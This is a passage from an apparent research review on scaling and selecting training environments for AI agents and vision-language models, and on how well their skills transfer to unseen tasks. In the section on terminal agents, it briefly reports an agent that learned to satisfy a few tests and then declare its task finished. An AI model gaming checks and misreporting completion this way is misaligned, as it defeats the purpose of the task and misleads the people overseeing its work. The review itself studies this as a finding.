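The researchers also looked for the kind of conflict that can arise between Atari games, where the gradients of two tasks have a negative cosine. For environments *i* and *j*, this *cosine similarity* is

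cos(*gᵢ*, *gⱼ*) = (*gᵢ*·*gⱼ*) / (|*gᵢ*| |*gⱼ*|).

The cosine between the gradients *gᵢ* and *gⱼ* ranges from −1 to 1. A small training step of size *η* on environment *i* changes the error on environment *j* by about −*η*(*gᵢ*·*gⱼ*). The step therefore has little effect on *j* when the cosine is near zero, lowers the error more as the cosine approaches 1, and raises it more as the cosine approaches −1.

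The cosines were more extreme with images than with text, and several were strongly negative. Since the rules were the same in both versions, the extra conflict must come from the images or from how the model processes them. However, a cosine describes only one small training step, and two environments that conflict at one stage of training may not conflict later.

### Choosing 30 environments out of 200

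Zhu and colleagues then tried to choose environments that would teach different abilities without conflicting. They collected 40 attempts at each environment, half by Qwen3-VL-4B and half by Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model from Google. OpenAI's GPT-5 split the attempts into steps such as "identifying the target position" and merged steps that meant the same thing. It also marked each ability as either essential to the task or only useful, such as formatting an answer.

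The result is an *ability profile* for each environment, which lists the abilities it requires, how often they occur and which ones follow which. The 200 environments required 72 essential abilities in total.

The selection starts with an empty set *S* and repeatedly adds the environment *e* with the highest value of

*gain*(*e*, *S*) = *new coverage* − *redundancy* − *conflict*.

New coverage is a weighted count of the abilities in *e* that the chosen environments don't yet cover. Redundancy is the highest similarity between *e*'s profile and any profile already in the set. Conflict is the largest value of max(0, −cos(*gₑ*, *gₛ*)) across the chosen environments *s*, so only negative cosines count against *e*. The procedure stops when the set covers every essential ability, which took 30 environments.

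To test the selection, the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B on different sets with the same total number of examples. These are its scores on the 30 unseen environments, some of which require a single answer and others a series of moves:

| Training environments | Single answer | Series of moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 available | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 at random, spread evenly across human-defined categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
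| 30 with the most varied written descriptions | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| 30 chosen by ability profile and conflict | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| 34 chosen without checking for conflict | 18.5 | 6.8 |

Using 30 random environments instead of all 170 made little difference, so the number of environments mattered less than which ones were chosen. Variety in the descriptions didn't help either, but avoiding conflict did. The researchers based their selection on Qwen3-VL-4B, but the chosen set also beat a random set when they trained a larger Qwen model and a model from another family.

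Part of the advantage is efficiency. When the researchers trained on all 170 environments with 256 examples each, or 5.7 times as much data, the scores rose to 20.5 and 9.8, which almost closed the gap on single answers. These scores are hard to reconcile with the earlier scaling experiment, where a model trained on 60 unselected environments scored 36.4% on unseen ones, so comparisons are safer within each experiment than between them.

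The benefit hardly extended beyond games and puzzles. On three general tests of visual reasoning, the model trained on the chosen set gained 0.7 points on one, gained 1.9 on another and lost 0.4 on the third.

### Games that SIMA 2 had never played

Commercial video games are a harder test because their graphics, menus and rules vary much more than those of small puzzles. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that follows instructions in 3D games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a pretrained model, and trained it on recordings of people playing, mixed with some data like Gemini's original training data. They then used RL on tasks in the training games. Training covered ten environments, seven of them commercial games.

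The team held out two games for testing. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 succeeded at least once at 26 of 50 kinds of task, compared with two for its predecessor, SIMA 1. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, SIMA 1 could do little beyond opening the map or picking up nearby objects, while SIMA 2 could find a campfire and use unfamiliar menus. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games.

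The tasks are difficult for people too. Players new to these games completed about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of ASKA tasks on their first attempts. But the team warns against comparing these results directly with the agents', because people more often ran out of time, while the agents more often explored badly.

These results are evidence of zero-shot transfer to new environments, though many of the skills were familiar. ASKA involves gathering resources, building and fighting, as several of the training games do. SIMA 2 also made progress in The Gunk, a story-driven game with an unfamiliar suction tool, but a person gave it instructions throughout.

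It is harder to tell how much of this success came from the games and how much from Gemini. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. Pretraining on text and images was therefore not enough for either model to play well. Game training without Gemini doesn't seem to be enough either. SIMA 1, which had pretrained image encoders but learned language only from annotated gameplay, trained on nearly the same environments and still struggled in new ones.

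A plausible explanation is that Gemini supplies general knowledge, such as what a campfire looks like, and the agent learns to act on it by training on games. SIMA 2's ability to follow instructions in French and Chinese almost certainly came from Gemini, because all its gameplay training was in English. Its knowledge of Minecraft probably also came from pretraining, since much has been written about the game. ASKA is a better test in this respect because it only became available in June 2024.

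But SIMA 2 differs from SIMA 1 in its training data and methods as well as its underlying model, so comparing them can't show how much Gemini contributed. The team also didn't train the same Gemini model on one game, then three, then ten, to see whether adding games improves performance in new ones.

Game training in ten virtual worlds also made the model worse at subjects it already knew. The final version of SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15% lower on mathematics and 20% lower on science. The team describes these losses as modest, and they might have been larger without the original kinds of data in training.

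## Language models given more tasks and more environments

Researchers have often trained language models on different numbers of tasks or environments and measured their performance on unfamiliar ones. These experiments are common because text tasks are easy to collect and language models can now write whole environments.

### Instruction tuning

*Instruction tuning* fine-tunes a pretrained language model on many tasks, each introduced by a written instruction such as "Translate this sentence into French". Researchers hope the model learns to follow instructions in general, including those for tasks it was not trained on.

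In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, on many tasks. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and held out whole clusters. For example, to test whether the model could judge if one sentence follows from another, they removed every dataset of that type from training, along with the paraphrasing datasets, which are very similar. This is stricter than holding out one dataset at a time, because a model trained on several sets of movie reviews has already learned a task much like the one in another set.

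In one experiment, Wei and colleagues held out three clusters of tasks and trained on between one and seven of the others, for the same number of steps each time. Zero-shot performance on the held-out clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, which made almost no difference, and performance had not levelled off at seven. They added the clusters in only one order, largest first, so the experiment can't show which ones helped most.

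Instruction tuning improved performance on the held-out tasks for the two largest models but reduced it for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity.

Much of what transferred was probably the habit of following instructions. Training on the same tasks without written instructions led to much lower performance on held-out tasks. Instruction tuning helped on only three of seven tests that mostly required finishing a sentence, which the model had already learned to do in pretraining.

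Training a model to follow one collection of instructions can help little with another. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tested T0, an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on a different collection. They used 119 tasks that were new to their own model and scored answers by how closely the wording matched a reference answer. T0 scored 32.3 out of 100, barely more than the 30.2 of a similar model without instruction tuning. Copying the answer from an example in the prompt scored 28.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that their instructions differed too much in style from those T0 was trained on.

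Their own model, which was the same size, scored 62.0 after training on 757 tasks. They held out 12 categories of task and removed any training task that came from the same dataset as a test task. These scores aren't zero-shot, because the prompt included two worked examples. In a smaller model, leaving out the examples in both training and testing reduced the score from 54.3 to 45.0.

Each doubling of the number of training tasks raised the score on unseen tasks by about the same number of points. Adding more examples of the same tasks stopped helping at 64 per task. Training on more tasks could also make up for using a smaller model. A model trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, while a larger one trained on 128 tasks scored 48.4.

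Google later extended the approach to Flan-PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. According to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024), the model was trained on 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets and outperformed the original PaLM by 9.4% on average. *The Flan Collection* (2023) reports an experiment that trained smaller models on anywhere from 8 to more than 1,800 tasks. Scores on tasks included in every training run peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and declined less. Scores on tasks held out of training rose log-linearly across the whole range. Training on more tasks therefore caused some interference but still helped with new tasks, as it did in the simulated warehouse.

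A log-linear curve keeps rising, but each further gain takes more tasks than the last. Going from 900 tasks to 1,800 helps only as much as going from 100 to 200. The analysis also counts all tasks equally, and *The Flan Collection* cautions that going beyond 1,800 may not help further unless the added tasks are diverse and of good quality.

### How an environment for a language agent works

These models write one answer and stop, but an agent needs an environment that responds to each action. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, build environments from four parts:

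- The *instructions* describe the setting and its rules, such as when a shop accepts returns.
- The *tools* are functions the agent can call, for example to list a customer's orders or send a message.
- The *state* is the data behind the tools, such as the shop's database. The agent can't see it directly and has to learn about it by calling tools.
- The *checking functions* examine the state when the agent has finished.

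Suppose a customer wants to cancel one order and change the delivery address on another. The agent looks up both orders, cancels the first and updates the second, and the last two calls change the database. The reward is the share of the *K* checking functions that the final state *S* passes:

*reward* = (1/*K*) Σₖ **1**[*f*ₖ(*S*) = *true*]

Here **1**[…] is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 otherwise. If there are two checks and the agent forgets the address, it earns 0.5. Any series of calls that leaves the database in the right state earns full reward.

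A language model writes the code for each environment. A second model then makes 100 test calls, including bad requests such as deleting a file that doesn't exist, and a third checks whether the environment responded correctly. Song and colleagues discarded environments that passed fewer than 85% of these tests, which left 191. Each cost about a dollar to make, so building hundreds or thousands of them is now practical.

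### From no environments to 1,978

In one of the largest experiments, researchers at Renmin University of China and ByteDance built 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools, using data that an agent collected from the web (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Agent-World*). They trained models on progressively more of these environments and tested them on managing a database, searching the web, using tools over several turns of conversation and serving airline customers.

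The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. The gains were large between 10 and 500 environments and smaller after that.

The first score on this curve is a misleading baseline because it matches the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, before the study's training. In the full training procedure, a model first imitates 40,000 recorded attempts by a stronger ByteDance model and then practises 5,000 tasks with RL. The rise from that first score therefore includes what the model learned from the stronger model, as well as the effect of many environments. Dong and colleagues also don't say in their main text whether they kept the number of examples fixed as they added environments, so more data may explain part of the later rise.

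Half of the average gain came from web search, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%. Scores on the other three tests rose by about 13 percentage points on average.

### Adding environments without adding training

In *SCALER*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) turned programming-contest problems into 2,739 generators, each of which can produce endless versions of one problem at many levels of difficulty. They trained two small Qwen3 models on 8, 64, 512 or all 2,739 generators, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. The training budget stayed fixed, so a larger set meant less practice on each generator. Average scores on five tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose with each increase in the number of generators.

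Xu and colleagues call each generator an environment, but the model always reads a question and writes one answer. Zhang and colleagues reserve "environment scaling" for new sets of rules, so by their stricter definition this looks more like task scaling. The test is still fairly demanding because most of it is mathematics, a new domain for a model trained on contest programming problems. However, both models' pretraining had already included mathematics.

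The benefit of having so many generators looks small next to the benefit of RL on ordinary mathematics problems:

| Training data | Average score, 1.7B model | Average score, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| 7,500 mathematics problems | 38.9 | 52.0 |
| 103,000 mathematics problems | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| 2,739 SCALER generators | 40.2 | 54.3 |

Training on any of these datasets produced most of the improvement over the original models. The remaining advantage of one to three points is fragile, at least for the smaller model. The smaller model's average varied between 38.1 and 40.2 when Xu and colleagues changed the settings that decide when to replace a generator.

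Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, ran a simpler comparison at FAIR, a research laboratory of Meta. They used four kinds of synthetic problem about short programs:

- In *induction*, the model writes a program that fits a description and some examples.
- In *deduction*, it predicts the output of a program for a given input.
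- In *abduction*, it finds an input that produces a given output.
- In *fuzzing*, it finds a valid input that makes a program fail a test.

Researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 induction problems and another on 5,000 problems of each kind. The second copy did better at mathematics. It was slightly less likely to solve a new programming problem in a single attempt, but more likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts.

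Training on the mixture also worked better than training on 25,000 real math contest problems, both for this model and for one from Meta's Llama family. Adding more real problems would not easily have closed the gap, since going from 25,000 to 81,000 brought little improvement.

This is some of the best evidence that variety itself helps, because the model and the number of problems stayed the same. But the experiment tested only one mixture and compared it only with training on induction problems. If deduction is especially good practice for mathematics, 20,000 deduction problems might have worked as well as the mixture.

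### How much the first few environments teach

Song and colleagues also measured the effect of adding environments, but with supervised training instead of RL. They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate a larger model's attempts in up to 140 environments. Its scores on two tests of tool use rose most between 0 and 20 environments and more slowly afterwards. Each added environment came with its own examples, so the amount of data grew too. As with Agent-World, the model at 0 environments had none of this training, so the first 20 environments may mostly have taught general habits of tool use.

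The topics of the environments hardly seemed to matter. The researchers ranked the environments by how closely their descriptions resembled those in one of the tests, then trained one model on the most similar half and another on the least similar half. Both improved by about the same amount.

The kind of interaction mattered more. Some test requests leave out a detail that the agent has to ask for. On these, Qwen3-8B scored 22.0% before training, 23.5% after practising without a simulated user and 30.5% after practising with one. Neither kind of practice helped when the agent lacked a tool it needed, a situation that the training examples didn't include. An agent can apparently apply a way of working to a new topic, but only if it has practised it on another.

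Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, got good results from only 85 environments. They trained each of three sizes of Qwen3 on 50, 75 and 85 of them, using the same procedure each time, and scores for multi-turn tool use rose with each increase. The second rise was smaller, which Xu and colleagues interpret as diminishing returns. However, the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so one would expect a smaller gain even if every environment helped equally.

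They also compared their 8-billion-parameter model with versions of Qwen3-8B that other groups had trained on larger collections:

| Collection | Environments | Training tasks | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 29.2 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 32.7 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 33.4 |

The model trained on the collection with the most environments did worst, scoring slightly below the original model. The extra environments didn't necessarily do harm, because the three groups also used different training methods and wrote their tasks differently. Xu and colleagues, for example, rewrote requests to be vaguer, as real requests often are. Still, a developer couldn't have predicted the ranking from the number of environments.

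### Making environments harder

Developers can also change the environments they already have. In *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents*, Jing, Jiao and colleagues (2026) keep each task's goal but add obstacles to reaching it. For example, an agent that could open a record directly may now first have to recover an index, find a link and prepare an export. One round of these changes reduced DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate on one benchmark from 83% to 60%, and two rounds reduced it to 17%.

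Jing and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on attempts recorded in the harder environments. With equal numbers of recordings, these models beat versions trained on ordinary environments by 7 to 15 percentage points on three benchmarks. But the harder environments come from the same three benchmarks, so part of the gain may reflect practice on tasks similar to the test tasks.

Agent-World uses a similar method. After the main training, Dong and colleagues tested their agent in a sample of environments, found where it was weak and generated new tasks for those weaknesses. Two rounds of this raised their 14-billion-parameter model's score on database work from 29.5% to 38.1%. A model originally trained on EnvScaler's environments also improved, from 9.5% to 15.1%. An agent can therefore keep improving by practicing on better-chosen tasks, even without many more environments.

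### How general the transfer is

Most of the tests in the Agent-World, EnvScaler and EnvFactory experiments count as new environments on the scale of novelty. The databases and tools differ from those in training, but the agent still reads descriptions of functions, calls the functions and talks to a user. Some tests may be closer to the training, because Dong and colleagues took many of their themes from real services that language models can connect to, and one of their benchmarks tests agents on services of the same type.

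Average scores can also hide losses. EnvFactory raised Qwen3-8B's average on τ²-Bench, a customer service test, from 32.3% to 33.7%. The model's score rose from 32.0% to 44.0% for airline customers but fell from 21.9% to 13.2% for telecom customers. Agent-World's 8-billion-parameter model got much better at web search, but its score on one set of simpler single-turn function calls fell from 90.2% to 83.3%.

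Some reported averages are doubtful. Dong and colleagues report an average of 61.8% for that model on τ²-Bench, but its scores in the three areas average 54.6%. The higher figure is close to the model's average without the airline tasks, its weakest area. Either figure is a large improvement over Qwen3-8B's 26.2%.

Two studies can find opposite effects from training on the same environments, so small differences between studies of this kind mean little. Xu and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B on EnvScaler's environments lowered its score on the telecom part of the same benchmark from 21.9% to 15.8%, whereas Dong and colleagues found that it raised the score from 18.0% to 32.7%.

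Dong and colleagues did test their agents on tasks less like the training environments. The 8-billion-parameter model improved at software engineering and on the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, though it solved only 6.5% of them. It did no worse in mathematics. This is evidence of transfer to new domains, but the tests compare the finished agent with other models and don't vary the number of environments. By contrast, the model trained on EnvScaler's environments did worse than the original Qwen3-8B at repairing software and on one test of using a command-line terminal.

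Teams from ByteDance, Meta and Huawei took part in these studies, so the results give some idea of how large developers approach the problem. But the 2026 experiments that varied the number of environments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are far from the frontier. In the main table of *Agent-World*, even the 14-billion-parameter agent trained on Agent-World scored 13.3% on the benchmark of real services, compared with 54.7% for ByteDance's own Seed 2.0.

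Larger models may respond differently than smaller ones to added environments, as they did to instruction tuning in Wei and colleagues' experiments. A small vision-language model's performance declined beyond 60 environments. More capacity might prevent such a decline, but none of these studies tested that.

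## Which training environments transfer when their number is fixed

Zhu and colleagues got better results from 30 selected visual environments than from all 170 available. Researchers can find out what makes one environment more useful than another by holding the number fixed, or reducing it, and changing what the environments contain.

### One environment for training, three for testing

Liu and colleagues set the number to one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, by RL on a single environment and tested it on three others. The model reads and writes text in all four:

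- In *WebShop*, it searches an online shop for a product that fits a request.
- In *Sokoban*, it pushes a box across a grid to a target without getting the box stuck.
- In *ALFWorld*, it does household chores, such as slicing an apple.
- In *SciWorld*, it carries out experiments in a simulated laboratory.

The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, and a score near zero can't fall. The researchers therefore gave it a supervised warm-up on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on its own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. These are its success rates after the warm-up, before and after RL on each environment:

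| RL training on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average change on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% | |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | −6.7 |

The model improved greatly in whichever environment it trained in and got worse in all the others, so transfer was negative in all twelve cases. Liu and colleagues write that SciWorld and Sokoban lead to stronger generalization, meaning that training on these two lowered performance in other environments less.

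### What the less harmful environments had in common

Liu and colleagues identify two properties that are associated with smaller losses. *State information richness* is how much the agent has to read at each step, which they measure as the average number of characters in an observation. *Planning complexity* is how long and difficult a plan the task requires. They measure it as the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failed attempt as the maximum of 50.

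| Environment | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 |

SciWorld and Sokoban score fairly high on both measures, while WebShop needs less planning and ALFWorld has much shorter observations. The proposed explanation is that an agent in a demanding environment has to practise finding relevant details and planning ahead, which are useful elsewhere, whereas an agent in an undemanding one can succeed with shortcuts that work only there.

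Realism and similar wording predicted transfer less well. The model kept more of its skill at SciWorld after training on Sokoban (13.0%) than after training on ALFWorld (10.0%), even though ALFWorld's chores are much more like SciWorld's experiments than Sokoban's box puzzles are.

Four environments are very few for finding a correlation. Rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match exactly and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The environments' order in the first table has a rank correlation of 0.6 with their order by steps and 0.4 with their order by characters. With four items, an unrelated property would reach 0.6 or more about one time in five. The labels also depend on small differences, since SciWorld's 43.5 steps count as "high" and ALFWorld's 42.0 as "medium". Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

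ALFWorld training may also have caused the largest losses elsewhere because the model learned the most from it. To test this, the researchers doubled the training on Sokoban, which raised the gain there to 68 points, more than the gain from ALFWorld training. The average loss elsewhere grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points but stayed below ALFWorld's 6.7. The amount of learning therefore seems to explain only part of the difference.

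Stronger evidence comes from an experiment by Liu and colleagues. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to the observations, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page, but kept the goals, actions and rewards the same. They did this for ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, and the average success rate on the other environments rose from 17.5% to 19.7%. It had been 22.5% before RL, so the added details recovered a little under half of the loss. Success in the training environment changed by at most four percentage points.

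This supports the claim that longer observations reduce the damage. But the added text contains nothing the agent needs, so it may help only by making the exact wording harder to memorize. An environment with more useful information might not have the same effect. The researchers didn't vary planning complexity, because they couldn't easily do so without changing the task.

Transfer also depended on whether the model reasoned step by step. After training on ALFWorld, it succeeded at 30.5% of WebShop tasks when it reasoned in both training and testing, but at only 1.0% when it had to act without reasoning.

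### Harder tasks and unfamiliar interfaces

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, compared transfer between easy and hard tasks with transfer between environments. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their five environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft) and the grid world BabyAI.

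Skill carried over well to harder tasks in the same environment. When the larger model practised only easy WebShop tasks, its success rate on hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. The researchers had sorted the tasks by how often the model solved them before training, so the hard ones were those it had usually failed.

Transfer to other environments was much weaker. The larger model gained an average of 41 percentage points in the environment it trained on and 3.4 in the other four. The smaller one gained 51 and 3.3. The averages for the other four environments combine large gains and large losses. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%, probably because both environments require good search queries. Training on BabyAI lowered the same score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model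 had come to depend on such a list, which WebShop doesn't provide.

The small average gains seem to contradict the losses that Liu and colleagues found. Both studies include ALFWorld and WebShop. After training on ALFWorld, WebShop success fell from 38.3% to 30.5% in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but rose from 28.6% to 34.3% for Xi and colleagues' larger model. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues' model had just been trained on WebShop in its warm-up, so it had a recent skill to lose. The studies also used different base models and training settings.

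Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model on two of the five environments, one after the other, in all 20 possible ordered pairs. The model generally learned the second environment as well as when trained on it alone, and it forgot little of the first. For example, after it trained on WebShop and then TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5% to 86.3%. Training on all five in sequence worked about as well as mixing them.

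However, training on a second environment didn't reliably help with unseen ones. Training on TextCraft alone raised the WebShop score to 38.3%, but adding BabyAI afterwards lowered it to 23.0%. Order also mattered, since training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score almost 16 points higher than the reverse order. Two agents trained on the same two environments can therefore differ more from each other than either differs from the untrained model.

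### Discarding most of a large collection

An environment can also teach the wrong thing if its grader is faulty. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, built a large collection of synthetic environments for agents that work in a command-line terminal. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, checked these environments for eight kinds of fault, such as a weak test of the finished work or a grader that doesn't match the instructions. They found at least one fault in more than 60% of the environments. They didn't run the environments, so they probably missed some faults and flagged some sound environments.

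Yao and colleagues then removed environments in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed twice. About 3,500 remained, less than 30% of the original collection. They trained models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on this smaller set, a recipe they call River. On average, the improvement from RL was 106% larger than with the full collection on one terminal benchmark and 30% larger on another.

This is good evidence that a developer can discard most of a collection without losing performance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the faults. The second filter also removed very hard tasks, so the smaller set differs in difficulty as well as quality. The scores for the full collection come from Ivison and colleagues' report, and the two teams' set-ups differ slightly. A stricter test would be to train the same models on a random 3,500 of the original environments.

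An earlier experiment by Yao and colleagues shows how a poor reward can reduce transfer. They trained an agent on a different, unfiltered collection and gave it partial credit for passing some of the tests. Its scores rose on tasks like those in training but fell on benchmarks, apparently because it had learned to satisfy a few tests and then declare the task finished. Curves that plot performance against the number of environments don't show this kind of difference between collections.

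### Does RL teach skills, or when to use them?

Yao and colleagues suggest why so few environments can be enough. They distinguish *skills*, which an agent uses within a single step, from *behaviours*, which are patterns across several steps. Installing a package is a skill, while inspecting files before changing them and giving up on an approach that keeps failing are behaviours. They hypothesize that pretraining and supervised training provide the skills, and RL mainly teaches behaviours that select and combine them. They call this *agentic compositional generalization*. It extends a theory in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* about models that answer in a single turn.

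To test the hypothesis, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 record which of 60 skills appeared in a model's attempts at 589 tasks, before and after RL. Skills that often appeared together before RL still did so afterwards (correlation 0.83), but which tasks used similar skills changed a good deal (correlation 0.27). They interpret this as RL rearranging existing skills without adding many. Some of the change may be noise, though, since two sets of attempts by the same model would also differ.

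They then asked whether skills or behaviours better predict success, using a measure called *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A statistical model gives each attempt a score *s*, and

AUC = *P*(*s* of a solved task > *s* of an unsolved task) + ½ *P*(the two scores are equal),

where the solved and unsolved tasks are drawn at random. An AUC of 1 means that every solved task scores higher than every unsolved one, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

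After RL, a model that used 12 behaviours to predict whether a task was solved had an AUC of 0.74, meaning it would rank a random solved task above a random unsolved one about 74% of the time. A model that used the type of task and which skills appeared had an AUC of about 0.55. Before RL, the behaviour model's AUC was 0.64, and the skill model's was nearly the same as after RL.

The gap fits the hypothesis but is weaker support than it looks. The skill data record whether the agent tried something, not whether it did it correctly. Two agents may both attempt a database query, but only the one that knows the syntax will succeed. An AUC of 0.55 therefore doesn't show that skills are unimportant. Behaviours can also result from success or failure rather than cause it. For example, an agent that is stuck repeats itself, and one that has nearly finished can check its work.

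Yao and colleagues tested whether two of the behaviours that best predicted success, checking work before finishing and avoiding repetition, also caused it. When they rewarded agents for checking, the agents checked more often but their scores didn't improve. When they penalized repetition, agents repeated themselves less and scored higher. So avoiding repetition probably helps, while checking seems to accompany success without causing it.

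Two further experiments vary the breadth of each stage of training separately. In one, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 13,600 supervised examples from either a narrow or a wide range of sources. The two versions did about equally well before RL, but after the same RL, the version trained on the wider range did far better.

In the other experiment, they reduced the number of subject areas in the RL stage. These are the shares of held-out tasks that the model solved:

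| Subject of the test tasks | Before RL | RL on debugging and systems only | RL on all eight subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 43.5% | 52.2% | 54.3% |
| Systems | 26.2% | 46.4% | 52.4% |
| Building software | 34.4% | 45.9% | 42.6% |
| Data | 29.2% | 47.7% | 56.9% |
| Graphs | 28.1% | 53.1% | 68.8% |
| Numerical work | 45.5% | 57.6% | 69.7% |
| Security | 21.9% | 46.9% | 40.6% |
| Text | 44.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
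| All | 32.3% | 49.2% | 53.9% |

Training on two subjects produced more than three quarters of the overall gain, and the model improved in all six subjects it hadn't practised. Training on four subjects did as well overall as training on eight. There were about 300 test tasks in total, so the differences within a single subject are uncertain. The two-subject version had only about 800 environments, so its lower overall score could come from less variety or fewer environments.

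The test is mild because all the tasks come from the same collection and the agent always works in a terminal. These are new tasks on the scale of novelty, and habits that help with one, such as not repeating a failed command, are likely to help with the rest.

### Training on mathematics alone

Moving from mathematics to conversation is a larger change. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by RL, with a reward for correct answers. Another learned by imitating correct solutions, including the reasoning, from a larger model. These are their average scores:

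| Tests | Before training | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, medicine, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, common sense and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL in the second row, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

The problems were identical, so the training method caused the difference between positive and negative transfer in the last row. Imitation had a similar negative effect on the robots that Korniak and colleagues trained on loosely related tasks. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing models and found that the ones trained by RL transferred better, although the models differ in many other ways.

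For that comparison they use a *transferability index*:

*index* = 100 × (*average relative gain on other tests*) / (*average relative gain in mathematics*)

When a model has improved at mathematics, a positive index means that it also improved elsewhere, but the size of the index can mislead. A third copy, which imitated shorter solutions, has an index of 741.5 on the tests of science, medicine, code and planning, even though it did worse on them than the RL copy. Its index is so large because it is divided by the copy's improvement at mathematics, which was very small.

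About two thirds of the RL copy's gain in the second row came from one planning test, where its score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The imitation copy scored 68.6 on the same test. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught both copies so much about planning. Probably the original model already had much of the ability, and the copies learned to reason before answering or to give their answers in a form that the test accepts.

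### Turning a new task into familiar pieces

In July 2026, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab argued that some recombination of familiar steps can happen outside the neural network. According to shashikant86's summary in *RLM Code*, they argue that generalization can come from the *harness* as well as from training larger networks on more tasks. The harness is the software that controls what a model sees, how it divides up the work and how it combines the results.

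Their example is the Recursive Language Model. The harness stores a long document as a variable in a program. The main model writes code that cuts the document into pieces and sends each piece to another language model call, instead of reading the document directly. Each call gets a short problem of a familiar kind. According to the newsletter writer maeste, a system that Zhang trained on short tasks also worked on tasks 8 to 32 times longer, and on a different domain with the same underlying structure. The network without the harness didn't improve on these tasks.

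The same mechanism could also transfer a strategy to a task it doesn't fit. Suppose a model has learned to count emails containing a link by counting them in each piece and adding the totals. If it counts the people who sent emails in the same way, it will double-count anyone who appears in two pieces. Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, looked for this mistake in a Qwen model with and without training for the harness. Each version made it in 3 of 26 attempts. In a separate comparison, the difference in accuracy changed from −0.08 to −0.46 when Hurley changed only the random seed, so the experiment was too small to show whether such harm occurs.

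### What pretraining may already contain

Zhang and Khattab's approach works only if the model can already handle the pieces, and the same condition may apply to RL. In *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues used RL to train models to combine skills in one task. The models then got better at combining skills in a second task, where they had no such training, provided they had already learned that task's basic skills. Next-token prediction on the same data didn't have this effect.

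This makes any experiment that starts from a pretrained language model difficult to interpret. If an agent practises debugging and then does better at numerical work, RL caused the improvement, but the agent may have learned the numerical methods in pretraining. Comparing its scores before and after RL doesn't establish when it learned them, because a model can have a skill before RL and rarely use it at the right moment.

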